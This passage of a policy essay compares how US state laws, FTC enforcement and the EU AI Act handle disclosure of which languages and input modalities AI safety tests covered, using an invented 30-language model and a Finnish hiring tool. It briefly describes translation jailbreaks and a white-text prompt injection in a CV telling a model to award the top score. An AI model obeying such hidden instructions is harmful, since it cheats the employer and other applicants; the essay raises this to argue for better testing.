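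Still, this is the only one of the three formats that specifically asks developers to admit they did not test safety across languages. It also addresses modified versions, which matter a great deal for models that anyone can download and retrain. The card applies only to the exact release it describes, and anyone who retrains the model has to update or replace the card.

### A declaration for the invented model

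The developer of the invented 30-language model could combine the lists from EvalCards, the gaps from the safety card and the slice details from Onuoha and colleagues. The result might look like this, with all figures invented:

- Version: 2.1, safety tests in November 2026
- System: the model alone, through the API, without product filters
- Requests: single requests about violence, hate, self-harm and fraud, on the same topics in every language
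- Acceptable result: an unsafe-response rate of 5% or less

| Input | Language | Prompts | Origin of prompts | Native speakers who checked them | Unsafe-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | English | 1,000 | Writers in the US and UK | 3 | 1.0% |
| Text | Spanish | 600 | Human translation | 2 | 1.5% |
| Text | French | 600 | Writers in France | 2 | 1.5% |
| Text | Portuguese | 600 | Human translation | 2 | 2.0% |
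| Text | Arabic | 400 | Human translation | 2 | 3.0% |
| Text | Hindi | 400 | Writers in India | 2 | 2.5% |
| Text | Indonesian | 300 | Machine translation | 1 | 4.0% |
| Text | Swahili | 200 | Machine translation | 1 | 9.0% |
| Images | English | 500 | Writers in the US | 2 | 3.0% |

- Text, no safety test: Bengali, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Filipino, German, Greek, Hausa, Hebrew, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Persian, Polish, Romanian, Russian, Tamil, Thai, Turkish, Ukrainian, Vietnamese
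- Images, no safety test: every supported language except English
- Audio, no safety test: all 30 languages, because the developer had no spoken test set at release
- Other inputs without a safety test: long conversations, long documents, tool use, mixed languages, Hindi in Latin letters, spoken varieties of Arabic
- Corrections: a dated list and a contact address on the release page

This declaration takes about a page, whereas a bare list would need only a paragraph. Most of the extra length comes from the table, which shows which languages had acceptable results. Swahili did not, but a pooled figure for the eight text languages would hide that, because it would be 2.2%, comfortably within the developer's limit.

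The line about topics is there because "tested in Swahili" can refer to very different tests. Onuoha and colleagues mention one, to which Kenya's AI safety institute contributed, that checked whether AI agents commit fraud or leak private information. That test has no bearing on whether a model will write hate speech in Swahili.

A reader in Senegal can see from the origin column that the French prompts came from France. Peppin and colleagues warn that French data may centre on France and neglect Québec and Senegal, and that harmful prompts can lose their meaning in translation. If that happened to some of the 200 Swahili prompts, the model may have answered them harmlessly because they were no longer harmful, and the true rate could be higher than 9%.

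A company planning a Swahili chat service would have good reason to write its own test prompts before launch, or to launch without Swahili. A company planning a Hausa telephone service would learn that the developer had tested neither Hausa nor speech, leaving any safety testing to the company.

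## The case for declaring supported uses and punishing false claims

A lighter rule would spare developers most of that page. Each developer would publish what its model is for, including the languages and modalities it supports, and decide for itself what to test. The authorities would step in only if a developer claimed more than its evidence supported. Medical device makers already declare an intended use in much the same way.

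American law has most of a system for declaring supported uses and punishing false claims. California and New York have passed laws requiring developers of the largest models to list supported languages. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has acted against two AI companies whose claims went beyond their tests.

Declaring supported uses is attractive mainly because it costs little. A developer knows which languages it supports, so it can list them in minutes, without paying native speakers to check harmful prompts in 30 languages before a release. It can also change its tests as models change. How much customers learn depends on what the developer means by "supported" and how quickly someone acts when a claim is false.

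### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Even a large developer does not have to report on a model below the computing threshold, however many people use it.

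A frontier developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive's copy of the law, gives seven items that the report must contain:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- "the languages supported by the frontier model"
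- "the modalities of output supported" by the model
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

The developer does not have to name the languages in which it tested safety, or the modalities the model accepts as input. If the hypothetical 30-language model answers in writing, its developer could meet both requirements by entering "30 languages" and "text". A reader of that report would not learn that the model accepts speech, or that nobody tested spoken requests.

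The law also doesn't define "supported". Two developers could publish the same list of languages, even if one counts every language in the training data and the other counts only those in which the model passed a safety test. Developers may put the seven items in a model card or system card instead of a separate report, so a company that already publishes a card may need to add only a line or two.

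Large developers have further duties, nearly all of which concern catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A large developer must publish a framework for managing such risks and follow it. Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of these risks, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It must also report regularly to the state's Office of Emergency Services on risks from its internal use of its models.

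These summaries could list the languages used in a test for bioweapons or hacking, but the law doesn't require that detail. Tests of whether a model writes hate speech in Hindi or encourages self-harm in Swahili fall outside the definition, although they make up much of what developers report in their cards.

The ban on false statements is just as narrow. It forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban exempts any statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

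Suppose a large developer tests its bioweapons filter only in English and announces that the filter blocks requests for help with bioweapons. Someone then gets such a request past the filter in Hausa. The announcement concerned catastrophic risk, so the ban could apply. The developer would reply that it honestly expected the filter to work in any language, and a court would have to decide whether that was reasonable. This defence should weaken as more researchers publish failures in other languages.

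Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue, and only large developers face the civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty applies to false statements and to failure to publish a "compliant document". A transparency report with a false list of supported languages might count as such a failure, although this is not explicit in the law.

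Legislators chose this light approach deliberately. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists concessions to the bill's opponents, including the good-faith exception, a maximum penalty lowered from $10 million and the removal of independent audits. According to the analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

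An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required more. According to *California's SB 53*, the Future of Privacy Forum's guide to the new law, the requirements that legislators dropped included disclosures about testing. Legislators deliberately left detail about testing out of SB 53, though it is unclear whether anyone considered the languages of the tests.

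### New York and the federal government

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the same seven items and the same good-faith exception as California's law, so it has the same gaps.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
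|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Supported languages | Required | Required |
| Languages of safety tests | Not required | Not required |
| Output modalities | Required | Required |
| Input modalities | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Power to make detailed rules | Narrow | Broad |

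The last row may matter most. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that New York's Department of Financial Services can adopt whatever rules it needs to carry out the Act, while the responsible agency in California has no comparable power. The department could perhaps define "supported" so that a developer could list a language as supported only after testing safety in it. Adding a new item to the report, such as tested languages, would be a bolder use of the power, and a developer might challenge it in court.

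Both laws could also lose their force. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers them prime targets for a federal challenge, because an executive order from President Trump directs agencies to contest state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The president's national policy framework also calls for federal law to override state laws on AI development. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If both laws lost their force and Congress passed nothing similar, developers would have no duty under them to list even supported languages. The FTC could still act against false claims.

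### When "supported" includes safety

Some developers have given "supported" a stricter meaning than either state requires. For example, Meta's card for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from July 2024, listed eight supported languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Meta warned that the model might also write in languages that did not meet its thresholds for safety and helpfulness. It strongly discouraged developers from offering conversations in those languages without adding their own training and safeguards.

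A company in Bangkok could infer from this card that Meta had tested the model's safety in Thai and found the result acceptable. That is more than it could learn from a transparency report under SB 53. But Meta did not include the threshold or the Thai result in the card, and the company would also have to trust that the Thai test was as thorough as the English one.

In its April 2025 card for Llama 4, Meta extended its list of supported languages to 12 and put use in any others out of scope. It also declared its coverage of image inputs in a sentence or two, stating that it had tested the model's understanding of up to five images at a time and that anyone who used more should run further tests.

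Cohere's card for its 2024 model Command R lists ten main languages and 13 others that Cohere designed the model for, and warns that output in other languages is unlikely to be reliable. That is useful, but it isn't a safety warning, because unreliable output may be ungrammatical or wrong without being harmful. These cards are all old for this field, and Meta has since moved on to its Muse models.

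Under Meta's 2024 definition, the developer of the invented model would have to cut its list of supported languages from 30 to seven, because it tested text in only eight and the model missed the safety threshold in one of them, Swahili. The model would still answer in the other 23 languages, and many people would probably keep using it in them, as they did with the Mistral models that Peppin and colleagues described.

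### Workado's 98.3% accuracy

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It can act against false claims and against claims that the seller lacked adequate evidence for when making them. Two recent cases involved AI products that performed worse, or less evenly, than their sellers claimed. Neither product was a chat model, but a developer that tests safety in one language and makes a general claim has the same problem.

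Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, aimed mainly at marketers, advertisers and students. From November 2022 to June 2024, it advertised accuracy of 98% or more on text from ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and other systems. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway had built the tool's model for an undergraduate thesis and released it for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

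The 98.3% was a real result, but it came from academic text. The students had also tested their model on non-academic text and posted the results online. Its best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written texts was 74.5%. It recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written ones, which the FTC called barely better than a coin toss. Workado ran no tests of its own on the marketing copy its customers submitted.

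Of the two lower figures, accuracy is the share of all texts the detector classified correctly, and 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts it identified. If both came from the same test and half of its texts were by humans, the detector recognised about 96% of the human texts. Its overall accuracy would then have hidden its poor performance on AI-written texts, much as a pooled refusal rate can hide a language in which a model performs poorly.

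The FTC's final order of August 2025 bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence". The company must also keep its test data, a description of where the data came from, and its reasons for considering the data "sufficient and appropriate given the expected use cases". Under a similar requirement, a chat model developer that tested only with English prompts would have to record why those were enough for customers who write in Hindi.

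The public cannot see that record. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), an analysis of the proposed settlement, described a duty to post a statement of the evidence on any web page about the product within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such duty. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had asked the FTC to make Workado publish its detectors' effectiveness, which would have been close to a public declaration. It and another group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, also wanted independent testing. The FTC declined, replying that a ban on unsupported claims and a duty to keep the evidence were enough.

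Suppose a developer finds that its model refuses 99% of harmful requests in English, and advertises that figure to customers in 30 languages. Like Workado, it would be using a correct number measured on inputs unlike those many customers send. The FTC could argue that the claim was unsubstantiated for the other 29 languages, even if nobody had measured refusals in them. But the case would be harder than the one against Workado, because the FTC would have no published figure to compare with the 99%. The developer could also say that it had only reported a test result and promised nothing about other languages.

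Companies that build on someone else's model should probably worry more. Workado got into trouble for repeating another developer's result for a use that the result didn't cover. A company that supplies a Thai bank's chatbot could make the same mistake by copying a refusal rate from a model card into its American advertising.

### IntelliVision's "zero gender or racial bias"

IntelliVision sells face recognition software, which other companies build into home security products. The company claimed that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", ranked among the most accurate on the market and was trained on millions of faces. Some of these claims were on its website from late 2018 to early 2024.

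The FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* compares the company's claims with public tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST tested IntelliVision's software several times between 2019 and 2023 and found that its error rates differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023, the software was not among the 100 best at matching two pictures of the same person. The company had trained it on images of about 100,000 people and used software to create variants of those images.

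IntelliVision also claimed that nobody could fool its system with a photo or video. The FTC objected that the company's tests were insufficient to support such an absolute claim and did not measure how well the protection worked for different demographic groups. A developer that tried to bypass its safeguards only in English and then claimed they cannot be bypassed would have a similar gap in its evidence.

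Under the FTC's order, IntelliVision may not claim accuracy or lack of bias without competent testing. It must document the dates, methods and results of its tests, the number and source of the images, and any information it collected on demographics and skin tone. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) dates the final order to January 2025. The commissioners approved it 5-0, and those in office that August approved the Workado order 3-0.

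The word "bias" has several meanings, and Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, did not want the FTC to decide that unbiased software must have equal error rates for every group. But IntelliVision had not defined the word, and a reasonable customer could take its claim to mean equal error rates, so Ferguson concluded that the company had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation. He was the FTC's chairman by the time of the Workado order.

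"Safe" is at least as vague as "unbiased". Suppose a developer lists Hindi as a supported language and writes on the same page that the model "passed extensive safety testing". A customer could reasonably conclude that the testing included Hindi. On Ferguson's reasoning, the developer would need either to have evidence for Hindi or to say that it had tested only in English. A claim that a model is "equally safe in all supported languages" would be easier to challenge, because the developer would need results for each language to support it.

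This is the best legal argument for the lighter rule, since it gives developers a reason to state their coverage without specifically requiring them to. But both companies settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's reasoning, and Ferguson wrote only for himself. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing. The argument also depends on what readers infer from safety claims, which researchers have not yet measured.

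### Accurate lists and late penalties

If the invented model answers everyday questions well in all 30 languages, "supports 30 languages" is a fair description, even if the developer ran every safety test in English. Meta's 2024 definition would close this gap, but neither state requires developers to use it.

A ban on false claims also does little about developers who make no claims about safety. Savoldi and colleagues recorded no safety test for 24 of the 38 speech models they reviewed. If the developer of such a model makes no safety claim, the FTC has nothing to compare with the evidence. Stricter enforcement could make things worse by giving cautious lawyers a reason to replace "refused 99% of harmful requests" with "we take safety seriously". It could also lead them to write "refused 99% of harmful requests in English", which would be an improvement. Large business customers may push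 developers towards this more specific wording, because they have the staff to ask for figures.

Both FTC cases also relied on results that others had already published separately for each condition. The Norwegian students had posted separate results for academic and non-academic text, and NIST had posted error rates by group. If they had published only overall scores, the FTC would have had much more trouble showing that the claims were wrong. To check a claim about refusals in Hausa or spoken Thai, the FTC might have to pay for its own tests or wait for an academic team to run some. So the lighter rule works best where someone already publishes results by language, which is a large part of what supporters of coverage declarations want.

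Enforcement is also slow. Workado was making its accuracy claims by November 2022, and the final order came at least 33 months later, in August 2025. IntelliVision's claims had been public for about six years when the FTC announced its case. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after ten weeks. At that pace, a developer would release about 14 versions in 33 months, and any customers harmed by the first would have stopped using it long before any order.

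A company may pay little for a first offence. Workado's order includes no fine or refund, but it requires the company to email its subscribers, keep records and report to the FTC for several years. The FTC said when it announced the IntelliVision settlement that each violation of a final order could cost up to $51,744. A company with no previous order against it can therefore make an exaggerated claim and expect little worse than an order to stop.

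How often the FTC acts also depends on who runs it. In December 2025, it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company, saying the complaint had not met the law's requirements and the order unduly burdened innovation. Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026), another law firm's report, describes this as the first result of a White House instruction to review all existing FTC orders. But the FTC criticised the Rytr order for condemning a service merely because people might misuse it, which is different from punishing a false accuracy figure. The same leadership had approved the Workado order four months earlier. Claims that the seller's own evidence contradicts are probably still risky, but a vague safety claim based on English tests looks much less likely to attract the FTC's attention.

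States could strengthen the lighter rule at little cost by requiring developers to mark each supported language as tested or untested for safety, and to list input modalities too. The invented developer would add a mark beside each of its 30 languages. Customers could see the gap before they launched a product. Each mark would also be a specific claim, so an authority could detect a false one by checking the developer's records. This short coverage declaration would omit the prompt counts and error rates that make the full version expensive.

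## The European approach of showing that tests fit the expected use

When a developer lists the languages its product supports, customers still have to judge whether the tests were good enough for their purposes, even if the list shows which languages the developer tested. In the EU, the company selling the product makes that judgment first, and then a public authority does. The company has to test the product under the conditions in which people will use it, and keep the evidence. The authority can read test reports that the company doesn't publish, so a public list of tested languages is less important.

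This approach can avoid a lot of pointless testing. A company that sells only to employers in Finland needs tests in Finnish, and probably in Swedish, the country's other official language, but not in Thai. An authority can also check what a company means by "tested in Finnish" and object if the test was 50 machine-translated prompts. But everyone else has to trust the authority to check.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for products and the models inside them. High-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring, must go through a conformity assessment. Developers of general-purpose AI models must document them. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also test them for large-scale dangers. None of these rules expressly requires a developer to publish which languages its safety tests covered.

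### Dates and missing standards

Most of the rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems for purposes listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
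| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Hiring software is in the group with the December 2027 date, along with AI for education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Medical devices are in the last group.

If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the new duties start to apply to it, the company can keep selling the same type without extra requirements until it significantly changes the design. Replacing the underlying model might count as such a change, but the recital that explains this grace period doesn't mention it. New models appear every few weeks, so many companies will soon need to know whether it counts.

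One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, which are technical rules that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows the relevant standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on how a company manages quality, and are still working on the rest. No harmonised standard yet specifies how to test a high-risk system or how many Finnish examples a test needs. The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

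### Test data that fit the setting

The European Commission's *Article 10*, which covers data, comes closest to a requirement about languages. It requires the datasets for training, validating and testing a high-risk system to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. Paragraph 4 also requires them to take into account the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system.

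That phrase does not include the word "language", but it is hard to see how a test set of English applications could reflect an office in Finland where most applicants write in Finnish. The same reasoning applies to other aspects of the input. If applicants send photographs of their certificates, a test on typed text alone leaves out part of the setting.

The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, defines the system's intended purpose, which largely determines what tests it needs. If a provider limits its product to applications in English, it needs only English tests. But the Act's definition of intended purpose also includes what the provider says in advertisements and other sales material. A provider that advertises in Finnish that its software sorts Finnish applications would struggle to argue later that it had meant only English ones.

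Article 10 also requires providers to identify any gaps in their data that prevent them from complying with the Act, and to work out how to fill them. Providers therefore have to look for untested conditions, which neither California's SB 53 nor New York's law requires, but they don't have to publish what they find.

For systems developed without training a model, the data rules apply only to the test data. Many companies build software on a rented model and train nothing themselves. It is debatable whether this provision covers them, but either way their test data have to fit the setting where the software will be used.

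According to the European Commission's *Article 42*, a system trained and tested on data reflecting the setting of use is presumed to comply with paragraph 4 of Article 10. This saves the provider limited work, because showing that the data reflect the setting is nearly what paragraph 4 requires anyway. The presumption also doesn't cover the requirement for representative data in paragraph 3 or the separate rules on accuracy. Because it depends on training data as well as test data, a company that rents a model may be unable to rely on it without knowing, for example, how much Finnish was in the model's training data.

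### What customers learn from the instructions

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The provider has to declare the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. The instructions go to the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses the system, such as an employer.

The European Commission's *Article 13* lists the contents of the instructions. Three of the items bear on tested coverage:

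- the accuracy, robustness and security that the provider found in its tests and that users can expect, with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them
- "when appropriate", how well the system performs for particular groups of people
- "when appropriate", specifications for the input data, or other relevant information about the training, validation and test data

Under the first item, a provider that knows its software is less accurate in Finnish has to say so. A provider that never tested Finnish may not know, but the item also covers foreseeable circumstances. Researchers have studied performance differences between languages for several years, so a provider could hardly call a weaker result in Finnish unforeseeable.

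For the other two items, the provider initially decides what is appropriate. Its instructions could give a single accuracy figure for all applications, which can hide a weak result in Finnish just as a pooled refusal rate can. Applicants who write in Finnish are arguably a group whose results the provider should report separately, but the text doesn't settle that.

These items also concern how well the product does its job, while many published safety tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. A hiring tool could meet its accuracy target in Finnish and still follow an instruction an applicant hid in a CV. The security requirement in Article 15 should cover such attacks, so a provider needs to test for them separately.

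### Who reads the test reports

The detailed evidence goes into the technical documentation, which the provider compiles before selling the system. Annex IV lists its contents, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, incorporates the latest amendments. The documentation must describe the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and the measures of accuracy and possible discrimination. It must also include the test reports, dated and signed by those responsible. Annex IV doesn't name language as a characteristic, but a good description of a set of job applications would include the languages they were written in.

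Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up. This form could matter a good deal because many sellers of hiring software are small. Adding a field for the languages of the test data would take one line.

An outside body will rarely read the file before a hiring tool goes on sale. The German engineering association VDE explains that providers assess their own systems for most of the purposes in Annex III, including employment. *Annex VI*, the non-profit Future of Life Institute's copy of that part of the Act, calls this "internal control". The provider checks its own file against the requirements and declares that the system conforms. An authority can ask for the file later.

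In Europe, who judges the tests depends on the type of AI system. For hiring software, the provider judges them first, and a regulator may never do so. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, get more scrutiny. Their providers can assess themselves only if they follow harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications, and the standards on testing don't exist yet. AI in medical devices often needs an outside assessment under the rules for those products.

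### Modalities for customers, languages for authorities

A general-purpose model may end up in thousands of products, so its developer can't test it for each setting. The Act instead requires the developer to pass on information. Annex XI lists what the developer must document for the authorities, and Annex XII lists what it must give to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own systems. Both annexes cover the modalities of inputs and outputs and some information about the training, testing and validation data, but neither mentions language.

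Most large developers use the EU code of practice to comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. A developer that hasn't signed must meet the same legal duties by other means.

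The code's *Model Documentation Form* puts the items from both annexes in one place, with a box showing who should receive each one. Here is what it contains about coverage:

| Item on the form | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output modalities | On request | On request | Yes |
| Intended or prohibited uses | On request | On request | Yes |
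| Language of training, testing and validation data | On request | On request | No |
| Results of safety tests | Not on the form | Not on the form | Not on the form |

Language appears once on the form, as an example under "scope and main characteristics" of the data. The recommended length for that item is 200 words, which also have to cover subject areas, geography and modalities for all three kinds of data. A developer could write "mostly English, with more than 100 other languages" without saying which languages were in the test data. The form also does not make clear whether "testing data" includes the prompts in a safety test.

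A downstream provider in Europe therefore learns from the form which inputs the model accepts, but not which languages it supports. California requires developers to disclose the languages but not the inputs, so a company in Helsinki might have to read a Californian transparency report to find out whether the model it rents supports Finnish.

Authorities don't automatically receive the completed form either. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a copy of the code's chapter on documentation, requires the AI Office to state its legal basis and purpose when it requests information, and to request only what is strictly necessary for its work. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. Everyone who receives the information must protect trade secrets. The code encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information, but doesn't require them to publish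 it.

Downstream providers do have the right to ask for further information if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet their own duties under the Act. The developer normally has to answer within 14 days, although it can still protect trade secrets. This right seems to cover questions such as "In which languages did you test safety?" But the downstream provider has to think of asking, and a form with an empty space for languages would have prompted it to.

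Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation if they meet certain conditions and the model has no systemic risk. Companies that build on such models may have only the public model card, which often contains little about how the developer tested safety.

### Testing for systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It requires developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them for danger only if the models have systemic risk. The code's chapter on these models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of many people. Developers must also look for other risks, such as discrimination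 and hateful content. But occasional insults in Finnish would probably be too small in scale to count as a systemic risk under the Act.

Several provisions affect what a developer has to test or report:

- Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk".
- Appendix 3 requires tests that are rigorous, match the expected use of the model and check whether attackers can get around its safeguards.
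- Measure 7.2(2) requires the Model Report to describe foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for releasing the model would no longer hold.
- Measure 7.3(1)(e) requires all relevant results, with an account of the tests, the tasks and the scoring.
- Measure 7.6 requires an update if something seriously undermines the external validity of the tests.
- Measure 10.2 requires a public summary where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

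The code is therefore explicit about modalities. If criminals could use a model's voice to manipulate people over the phone, a developer that tested only text would have trouble claiming that it had followed Measure 3.2. No measure requires developers to say which languages they tested in.

The AI Office might still learn which languages a test covered by looking at samples from it. A Model Report has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. But five samples are too few to show which languages a test covered. If 90% of the prompts were in English, all five samples would be in English about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The Office could then easily mistake the test for an English-only one, and it couldn't identify the other languages from the samples.

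The public gets much less detail, because the summary published under Measure 10.2 needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards, and the developer can remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A developer could tell the AI Office that it had tested its bioweapons filter only in English and leave that out of the published version. The developer doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that the code treats as similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed.

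### Does external validity include language?

The code's glossary uses "external validity" in its usual sense. Developers can demonstrate it, for example, by documenting the test environment, its diversity, and how it differs from the real world. Whether this requires developers to name the tested languages is open to interpretation.

On a broad reading, the code requires a developer to disclose that it tested only in English. The EU has 24 official languages, and people will use a widely sold model in all of them. An English-only test obviously differs from that real-world context, so a developer documenting the differences has to mention it. Measure 7.2(2) also supports this reading. If the developer's case for releasing a model rests on a filter that it tested in English, an attack in Estonian is a foreseeable condition under which the case might fail. The code also says that signatories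 should interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

On a narrow reading, the developer can choose other evidence. The glossary gives documentation of the test environment as one example of what a developer "may" show, and adds that the right evidence will differ between risks and methods. "Environment" could mean the tools, computing power and simulated setting the model had during the test. Measure 3.2 requires coverage of relevant modalities but doesn't mention languages, which suggests that the omission was deliberate. The code's documentation form does mention language, but separate groups wrote the two chapters, so the difference in wording may be an accident.

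The broad reading is more convincing for tests of safeguards than for tests of capabilities, because attackers can choose which language to use against a filter. Appendix 3 requires developers to test safeguards against jailbreaks "at a breadth and depth appropriate" to how much they rely on those safeguards, and translating a request is one of the oldest jailbreaks. Under either reading, a developer that relies heavily on a filter but has tested it in only one language would have a weak case that its testing was appropriate.

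The AI Office could settle the matter by asking every signatory which languages its safeguard tests covered, but it may not have enough people to study the answers. The European approach needs experts more than most because it relies on their judgement instead of public lists. When the code came out in July 2025, the chairs of the groups that drafted the safety chapter said in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute that the Office urgently needed more technical experts. They supported a proposal to expand its safety unit to 100 people.

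### A hiring tool sold in Finland

Suppose a company in Tampere sells software that scores job applications. The company sends the applications to a general-purpose model rather than training its own. The model's developer has signed the code and has tested the model's safety only in English. Employers in Finland receive applications in Finnish, Swedish and English.

The English tests might miss at least two problems. The model may decline to guess an applicant's ethnic background when asked in English but guess it when asked in Finnish. An applicant may also use white text to hide a Finnish sentence telling the model to award the top score, and the model's defences may work only against English instructions.

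The Tampere company has to find the gap because, as the provider of a high-risk system, it needs test data that fit Finland, whatever testing the model's developer did. The developer has no duty to test in Finnish just because one of its customers sells in Finland.

| Document | Who writes it | Who can read it | Would it reveal the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form items for downstream providers | Model developer | Tampere company | No, only modalities and uses |
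| Form item on the language of data | Model developer | Authorities, on request | Perhaps, if it describes safety tests separately |
| Model Report, if the model has systemic risk | Model developer | AI Office | Perhaps, from samples and test descriptions |
| Answer to a direct question | Model developer | Tampere company | Yes, if the developer answers fully |
| Technical documentation | Tampere company | Authorities, on request | Yes, if the company tested in Finnish |
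| Instructions for use | Tampere company | Employers and the public | Perhaps, depending on what the company considers appropriate |

The company doesn't automatically receive any information showing that the tests were only in English. It could look for the developer's system card, but many system cards don't state which languages were tested. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 is unusually specific, but even there the company would have to infer that Finnish wasn't tested from its absence among the seven languages listed. Only two of the seven, English and French, are official EU languages.

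The company's best option is to ask the developer, explaining that it needs the answer to comply with Articles 10 and 15, which is the kind of reason that counts under the code. The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model, setting out the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. The European Union's 2026 amendments keep this duty even for open-source general-purpose models. A large software company could use the agreement to demand results by language, but a small one will more likely have to accept the developer's standard terms, which may not cover Finnish.

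If the company never asks, its own tests are the last chance to find the problem before the product goes on sale. Testing scoring accuracy on Finnish applications would be a good start, but it could miss both the guesses about ethnicity and the hidden instructions. The company would have to test for those specifically, and because it assesses its own system, no outsider will point out if it forgets to.

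An employer that buys the software can read its instructions, and so can anyone else, since Annex VIII of the Act requires providers of most systems listed in Annex III to enter them in a largely public EU database. This is the closest the European rules come to a public declaration of test coverage. If the instructions specify "applications in English", a careful employer will know not to use the software for Finnish ones. But neither the employer nor an applicant will learn much about which languages the tests covered if the instructions give only an overall accuracy figure.

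The Finnish authorities can demand the technical documentation and ask the AI Office to obtain the item on language from the model's developer. A body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality ombudsman, can request documents through the authority that supervises the product. If the same corporate group had made both the model and the hiring software, the AI Office would generally supervise the software. In either case, an official would probably read the documentation only after a complaint, and a rejected applicant has little reason to suspect that the language of a safety test was to blame.

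The company doesn't have to compile that file until 2 December 2027. If it starts selling the software before then and doesn't change the design, an authority that investigates a complaint in 2028 may find no Finnish tests to read.

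## The case against publishing coverage lists

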